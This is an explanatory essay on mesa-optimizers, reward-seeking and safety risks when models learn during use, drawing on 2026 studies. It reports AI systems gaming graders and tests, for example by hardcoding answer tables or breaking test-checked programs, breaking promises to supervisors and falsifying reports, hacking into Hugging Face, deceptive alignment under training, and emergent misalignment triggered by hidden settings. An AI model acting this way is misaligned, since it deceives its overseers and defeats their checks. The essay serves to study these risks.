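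The developers could uncover the red-door problem by adding blue doors to the training mazes. That might not work against what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a network pursues the base objective only as a means to something else. Such a network would go to the blue doors as long as it expected training to change it if it didn't. To do this, it must have an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, know that training is selecting it for something, and expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues thought that no system in 2019 was a dangerous mesa-optimizer, and they argued from theory instead of trying to build one.

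### The analogy with evolution

Evolution selects organisms, roughly, for how many copies of their genes they pass on. Plants respond in fixed ways, but people make plans. They rarely plan to spread their genes, and some decide not to have children. In this analogy, evolution is the base optimizer and the human brain is a mesa-optimizer with a different objective. Hubinger and colleagues offer the analogy as an illustration, and to some extent as proof, that this can happen, though they add in a footnote that they "do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny".

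Critics can point out, as the paper does, that evolution selects DNA, which determines brain structure only indirectly, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts every weight in response to what the network has just done. On this view, training is more like a person's upbringing than the evolution of a species, and children often do adopt the aims their parents reward.

Inner learning makes the analogy with evolution somewhat closer again. In a network that learns in its state, the weights correspond to genes and the state to what a person learns in a lifetime. Gradient descent selects the weights, but the state also depends on what the network has read or done since. If an input is much longer or stranger than any in training, no training step has corrected what the network learns from it. During training, though, gradients pass back through the state to the weights, so training can correct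 a bad habit of learning far more precisely than natural selection can.

### A learner, an optimizer and an agent

Simple programs can learn without having aims, so a network that learns need not have them either. A learner updates its estimates from data, an optimizer searches for options that score well, and an agent with lasting aims acts to bring about results well beyond the task at hand. People do all three, which makes it easy to assume that anything that learns must also have aims.

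The least-squares program that found the line 2x + 1 is a learner, but it solves an equation without comparing lines. A program that fits the line by gradient descent is also an optimizer, because it repeatedly moves to a line with a smaller error. Both programs arrive at the same line, so one cannot tell from the line alone whether a program searched for it.

Von Oswald and colleagues meant this second kind of program when they called their transformers mesa-optimizers. The name fits the 2019 definition fairly well, because that definition counts learning algorithms as optimizers. A single attention layer is a doubtful case, since it can produce the result of a gradient step without computing the error. But the objective is very different from the one that worried Hubinger and colleagues. A dangerous mesa-optimizer would choose its outputs for their effects on the world, whereas the transformer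 reduces its error on items it has already read and adjusts only the coefficients of a prediction rule. If a false prediction would lead a user to supply easier data next time, the transformer's calculation would not include that effect, and the training data never depended on its predictions.

A bandit player is closer to the feared case because it acts. Suppose it has two pulls left. One machine pays 55% of the time, and the other is untried, with every payoff rate equally likely. A player that searches would compare its options like this:

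- Pulling the familiar machine twice wins 1.10 times on average.
- Trying the new machine first wins half the time. After a win, the chance of another is 2/3, so the player stays. After a loss, it goes back to the familiar machine. The average is 0.50 + ½ × 0.67 + ½ × 0.55, or about 1.11.

The player therefore tries the new machine. This player is an optimizer as well as a learner, but a player that had stored the right move for this situation would make the same choice without searching.

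Neither player has goals that extend beyond an episode. The searching player counts only the wins from its two pulls. It wouldn't sacrifice a win to get better machines in the next episode, and training didn't reward this, because each episode was scored separately.

Still, inner learning can affect what a network pursues as well as what it knows. If someone gave one of the bandit-playing networks false rewards for pulling the worse machine, it would presumably settle on that machine. Its weights determine how it responds to rewards, but what it pursues in a given episode depends on the rewards it receives.

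### Steering without searching

*Selection vs Control* distinguishes comparing options from steering towards a target, and Abram Demski later applied this distinction to trained networks. A mesa-searcher generates and evaluates options, while a mesa-controller steers effectively towards some result and may do so without comparing options.

An agent in the maze might have learned only to walk towards the largest patch of red. It would reach the same furniture as an agent that plans a route there. So a network can have the wrong aim without being an optimizer in the 2019 sense, and a developer who looked only for internal search would miss that aim.

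Search matters more when something unexpected happens. If a wall blocks the way, the agent that walks towards red may get stuck, while the planner can find a way round. But the planner depends on its model of the maze. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* illustrates this with a pile of rocks. Someone who records the rocks' weights in a spreadsheet and then searches it can go wrong because the scale drifts or the data are corrupt, whereas comparing the rocks directly on a balance requires only that the balance works. Many feedback controllers also work well even with a slightly wrong model of what they control.

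It is hard to tell which kind of system training has produced. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained recurrent networks to find food and survive in randomly generated arenas. The networks had no built-in planner, but they developed structured exploration, memories of food patches and "implicit future planning". Detecting these required analysis tools modelled on those of neuroscience. This is good evidence that reward training can produce behaviour that takes the future into account. It is weaker evidence that the networks compare possible routes, because a mesa-controller could behave the same way without doing so.

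### Models that side with their grader

Researchers can now study more directly what reward training produces in language models. During this training, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. A model that does what its developers intend will behave like one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

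They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. A second copy trained on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents described the preferences but not how any AI responded to them. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. If R is the share of programs in style f, then the model's tendency to side with the grader is

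R(grader prefers f, users the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users f)

A model that ignored both preferences would score zero. The published averages use log-odds so that styles that are already very common or very rare count fairly.

To check the method, the team trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every test. The exceptions were three of the four sets of coding tasks, where the model trained to please users seemed to favor the grader slightly.

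The researchers then tested models from four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided more with the grader as training went on. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

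In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. This time, the documents described either a grader that rewards completing tasks and a leadership that values honesty, or the reverse. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the grader was described as rewarding completion and 9% when it was described as rewarding honesty, a difference of 78 percentage points. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a difference of 16 points. In a second test, which involved falsifying reports, the grader's described preference also affected the late version much more than the early one.

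One transcript shows something close to a search. The late version considered admitting that it could not finish the task, predicted that the tests would then fail, and decided to make the promise and break it. In writing, it compared the two options by the grade it expected for each. However, the researchers selected this transcript as a striking example, and they warn that a model's written reasoning often does not match its final action.

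The experiment does not establish why the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish between a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other aim. A learned habit of doing whatever gets good marks could also produce these results, without any plan beyond the task. Because the researchers put the new beliefs into the weights, the results concern what outer learning has produced and don't show that a model acquires aims through inner learning.

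The effect may also depend on the model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reward training, but did not find it. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the o3 results, but it is a reason not to assume that all reward training has the same effect.

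### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Training can make a trait more common without rewarding it. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the model thinks about the grader in 60% of its correct answers but only 20% of its wrong ones, or 40% of all answers. If training made the model produce only answers like the correct ones, the share would rise to 60%, even though the reward depended only on correctness. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a very simple artificial policy. A trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it was correlated with good actions and less common when it was correlated with bad ones. The trait could not spread if no action showed it initially.

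*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures during reward training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

A simpler model in *Physics of RL* helps to explain why. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on skills specific to that environment. The average reward is then

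p × (reward when seeking reward) + (1 − p) × (reward when using local skills)

where p is the probability that the model reasons about reward. Suppose training makes 10,000 updates. With 10 environments, each local skill gets 1,000 of them, but with 1,000 environments it gets only 10. If reasoning about reward transfers perfectly, every update can improve it in both cases. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more environments it needs to win out.

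This resembles the 2019 argument for search, in which training also divides its effort among N situations while a general method works in all of them. It also has the same limitation. Variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over useful general skills, because arithmetic and careful reading also transfer between environments. *Physics of RL* assumes that reasoning about reward gives the model an advantage from the start and that local skills barely transfer. The framework by van der Weij and colleagues describes which way training pushes a trait, but it doesn't establish that the model will develop an internal search or aims that outlast a task.

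### Does reward-seeking lead to lasting aims?

The strongest case for concern no longer depends on finding a hidden search. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), a co-author of the o3 study, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A well-known boat-racing program hacked its reward by going round in circles to collect points, though it had no concept of a reward. A coding model might seek reward and still behave well, for example if it considered cheating on its tests but decided against it because a grader would probably notice.

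Meinke argues that competent reward-seekers generalize badly. They behave well under oversight, but will misbehave as soon as they expect the grader to be absent, imperfect or easy to fool. He gives the example of models that hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that action, so he thinks the models arrived at it by pursuing a high score. More training examples may not solve the problem, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader's preferences does as well on them as an aligned model.

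A sceptic can accept that models seek reward and still doubt that they have lasting aims. A model that only wants a high score on its current task has little reason to seize power or deceive its developers for years. When no grader is present, it might do what it thinks a good grader would reward. The learned algorithms that researchers have identified in detail fit lines, count outcomes or copy earlier text, and none has an objective about the wider world. Training also tends to remove aims that lower the reward, so a harmful aim could survive only if it made no difference during training or was well hidden.

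Much of the sceptic's case depends on tasks being short. The bandit player looks two pulls ahead because only two pulls count towards its score. If developers reward a model for the outcome of a project that takes weeks, planning over weeks becomes useful, and protecting the project from interruption may become useful too. The model's aim would still be limited to one project, but that limit would be a much weaker safeguard than it is in a game with two pulls left.

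## What changes for safety when a model learns during use?

A model that learns during use can behave differently after months than it did in testing, even if it is not a mesa-optimizer and has no aims of its own. Suppose a company sends 1,000 harmful requests to a new customer-service model, each in a fresh conversation, and the model refuses them all. The company can then be 95% confident that the model would comply with fewer than 0.3% of such requests. But that figure applies only to fresh conversations. The company has not tested how the model responds after it has served a hundred customers and kept notes on what pleased them.

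What a model does depends on its weights θ, on whatever it has learned since its release, s, and on the current request x:

p(action | θ, s, x)

If only s changes, customers are using the same model the company tested, but the company tested it with very few values of s. If θ changes too, customers are using a different model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) is mainly about this second case. Its example is a coding assistant whose weights change with user feedback. Some users object when the assistant refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate reason, so it gradually learns to refuse less. The refusal tests from before its release then no longer describe its behavior, even though nobody has attacked it. This example is hypothetical, but researchers have measured similar changes in models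 whose weights stayed fixed.

### Picking up a character from the prompt

Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, prompted Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, with harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler. Each fact was written as a question and a first-person answer, about his birthplace or favourite music, for example. With about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its answers to unrelated questions also changed. Another model scored how well these answers fitted a well-behaved assistant, and the average fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53 after five to ten facts, and to between 20 and 30 after 32. GPT-4.1 changed less, still scoring 70 to 80 after 32 facts.

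The change was abrupt, as expected if the model weighs evidence in the Bayesian way described earlier. Suppose the odds against the Hitler character start at 729 to 1, and each fact makes it three times as likely relative to the ordinary assistant. After three facts the odds are still 27 to 1 against, so a test that stopped there would find almost nothing wrong. After six facts the odds are even, and after nine they are 27 to 1 in favour.

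The ability that lets a model infer a useful task from a few examples also lets it infer a person from a few facts. Nothing in the inference distinguishes a task the user wants from a character the user doesn't want.

Similar things happen when learning changes the weights. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which is called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 6,000 examples of insecure code are enough to make a model praise dictators. Most of the effect disappears if the same code is presented as material for a security course, so it depends mainly on the intent that the examples imply. The paper also reports that the bad persona was already present in the model's activations before any fine-tuning. Strengthening it there, without any training, produced misaligned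 answers up to 45.4% of the time.

There are reasons to be cautious about the Hitler result. Someone who tried to reproduce it found that Llama often identified the text as a profile of somebody and answered neutrally, and the researchers agreed that the effect is largely role-play. Role-play would be less worrying if the model dropped the role when something was at stake, but the experiment tested only answers to questions. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell less, from about 91 to 74. The method also failed completely with lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, even with 90 examples, although fine-tuning on these lists had changed models' behaviour in earlier work. Context seems to work mainly when it points to a character the model has already learned well.

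Context can also change a model's behaviour without suggesting a character. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas, safety and politics before and after a conversation or a long reading. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political answers just from reading. Some of these shifts may be reasonable responses to good arguments. For safety testing, it matters more that stated positions and actions changed by different amounts and at different times. After debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% of its stated positions but 40% of the choices it made when it had to act. When another model tried to persuade Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-5, their stated positions changed in the first few rounds, while their actions kept changing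 as the conversation got longer. A short test that only asks a model for its opinions could therefore miss much of the change.

### Learning what the scorer likes

Many systems now show a model its own earlier attempts and feedback on them so it can improve them. If the feedback is a poor measure of what people want, the model may learn to satisfy the measure instead.

Two papers from 2024 gave early descriptions of reward hacking that develops during use. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues had GPT-3.5 revise college application essays five times, with a second copy of GPT-3.5 as the judge. The judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while human readers' scores stalled and then fell. A copy of the judge that had not seen the earlier drafts agreed with the human readers, so the gap came from the history that the writer and judge shared.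 The effect was weaker in GPT-4. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by Pan, Jones and colleagues, looked at side effects. A model that repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement also made them more toxic.

Newer models have the same weakness, at least in programming. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models programming problems in which the expected answers to two tests were swapped. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four smaller models did worse after revising their programs than on their first attempt, because they broke correct programs to fit the wrong tests. Claude's accuracy fell with each revision, although it rose with each revision when the tests were correct. GPT-5 tended to switch its program back and forth, depending on which test it had just seen.

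Few of these errors look like cheating. For most of the models, the most common error was to treat the first reading of the problem as mistaken and solve a different problem. A model that relies on its feedback will do this whenever the feedback is wrong, though relying on feedback is usually a good policy. Training can change how much a model relies on feedback. Ordinary reward training increased the number of such errors by a small model, Qwen3 8B, from 229 to 855. Adding examples of wrong feedback to the training reduced the number to 85, but the model then did slightly worse on a separate set of problems.

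Longer runs give a model more chances to find a gap between the measure and the goal. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that included speeding up small programs for graphics chips. After 10 steps, 26.4% of the chip programs ran faster in the test the agent could see but brought no gain in realistic use. After 100 steps, 57.8% did. These figures probably overstate the problem, because even without cheating, a program can become faster in isolation without speeding up a whole system. Asking the agents to review their own work for exploits helped with the chip programs in some settings. On a second group of tasks, prompting a review after every improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

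*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same team, separates honest failure from cheating more clearly. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with one visible and one hidden set of tests. One agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a table of stored answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The surrounding program kept the table because it had the higher score. But deliberate exploits like this were rare. Most of the gap between visible and hidden test scores came from programs whose parts worked separately but not together, and stronger models had smaller gaps.

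An AI system can improve on a score without exploiting the scoring more often. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), AI systems repeatedly rewrote the software around a research agent and kept the versions that got better grades. On 38 tests of a different kind of task, the agent went from exploiting the scoring in about 21 cases (55%) to about 12 (32%). An agent designed by people did so in 39%. The researchers had kept the signal used inside each run separate from the grade used to choose between versions, which may have helped, but they can't say which changes caused the fall.

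### Notes that outlast the conversation

So far, everything the model learned disappeared when the conversation ended, but a memory file lets it keep what it learned. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, work through ordinary programming problems and write down the strategies that helped. They then asked it to write harmful software. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. It produced working harmful code for 0.6% of requests without the notes and 20.6% with them, so more than half of its additional attempts failed. Neither the problems nor the notes were meant to encourage harm.

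In another experiment, the notes recorded what earlier customers or patients had liked. Seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the notes and handled a new case in which the popular action was the wrong one. They chose it 71.8% of the time on average, but never chose it without the notes. The researchers wrote the notes to make the wrong choice tempting, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

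A third experiment let the notes build up naturally. A customer-service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test cases every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. The researchers could trace the change in the logs to a refund that the agent gave, some time after round 50, to a customer who had no good claim to one. The customer left a high rating, and from then on the agent treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. This was a single run with a fairly old model, but it shows that one experience can be enough to make an agent's behaviour much worse.

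If many copies of a model share one memory, they can all pick up such a lesson from a single customer. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses these risks, and its main concern is shared memories that people can't read. It also points out that learning during use weakens the safeguard of leaving dangerous material out of the training data, because a model that learns well can pick up the same material later, possibly in pieces that look harmless one at a time.

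### What a person can check

Written notes are the easiest form of learning to inspect. A person or a program can read them, block an entry before the agent saves it, or delete it afterwards. But a reader can't always tell how a note will affect what the agent does. "The customer got a refund and gave five stars" is true and sounds harmless, but the agent can draw a harmful conclusion from it. Because notes are text, an agent could also pass on everything it has learned by copying a few files.

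Stored activations are harder to read. Researchers can extract some information from them, as the work on task vectors showed, but no one can read through a long memory of activations and say what it contains. If each stored block comes from a known document, a checker can at least read the document. The hardest case would be an agent that reads and writes such a memory without producing any words, because it could reason at length without that reasoning appearing in the text that monitors read.

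Weight changes are the hardest to check and undo because there is no separate entry to delete. In the work on emergent misalignment, editing the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the bad character. Suppressing it during fine-tuning worked, but that requires knowing in advance what to suppress. Shao and colleagues found that models training on their own output became steadily less safe over 200 steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

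Testing the changed model again may not reveal the problem either. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on recipes, a tenth of them poisonous. These models almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but did so more often when the question had a maritime setting. A tester who didn't know this would have little reason to ask about ships. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned with the same share of poisonous recipes, also gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions, which would have been easier to catch.

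### Undoing and correcting

These differences are a good reason to store what a model learns as text for as long as that works well enough, as *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends. Learning that stays in the context window is safer still. Closing the conversation removes it completely, and the next user gets the model that the developers tested. Such learning also seems to stay fairly close to what training had already made likely, as the failure with cities and birds suggests. This is only partly reassuring, because training data includes many bad characters that a model could imitate.

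Context can also correct a model. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to take on the Hitler character, then put examples of normal assistant answers in its prompt. These examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the fine-tuning data, but only 14% after five, so this works best before the weights have changed much. Shao and colleagues told their agents to treat notes as references and make an independent decision. Refusals of harmful coding requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the rate of choosing the popular but wrong option fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. This one added instruction improved both results, but neither returned to its level without notes.

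If a model remembers what it did and is honest, it could explain its past actions better. Developers could also correct a mistake soon after it appears instead of waiting for the next version.

### Testing over long use

The longest of these safety tests cover ten rounds of conversation, 80,000 tokens of reading, 100 customers or 100 steps of revision. Benchmarks of learning from experience run for longer, but they measure skill rather than conduct. None of these tests lasts nearly as long as the months of work that companies want agents to do.

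Testers can invent a large memory for an agent, but making each entry follow from what the agent did earlier, as it would after months of real work, is much harder. They could instead copy the memories of agents already in use and test those at regular intervals, but this costs more and finds problems only after they have begun. If the agent also learns from the tests, it may learn to behave well only when it recognises one. Testers can avoid this by running each test on a copy of the agent and then discarding the copy.

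The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that passed its tests, retesting it automatically if it exceeds those limits, and keeping detailed logs of what it has learned. The limits would need a measure of drift that reflects behaviour, and no one has a good one yet. In the refund experiment, the agent's memory grew by only a few entries between its last good result and its first bad one.
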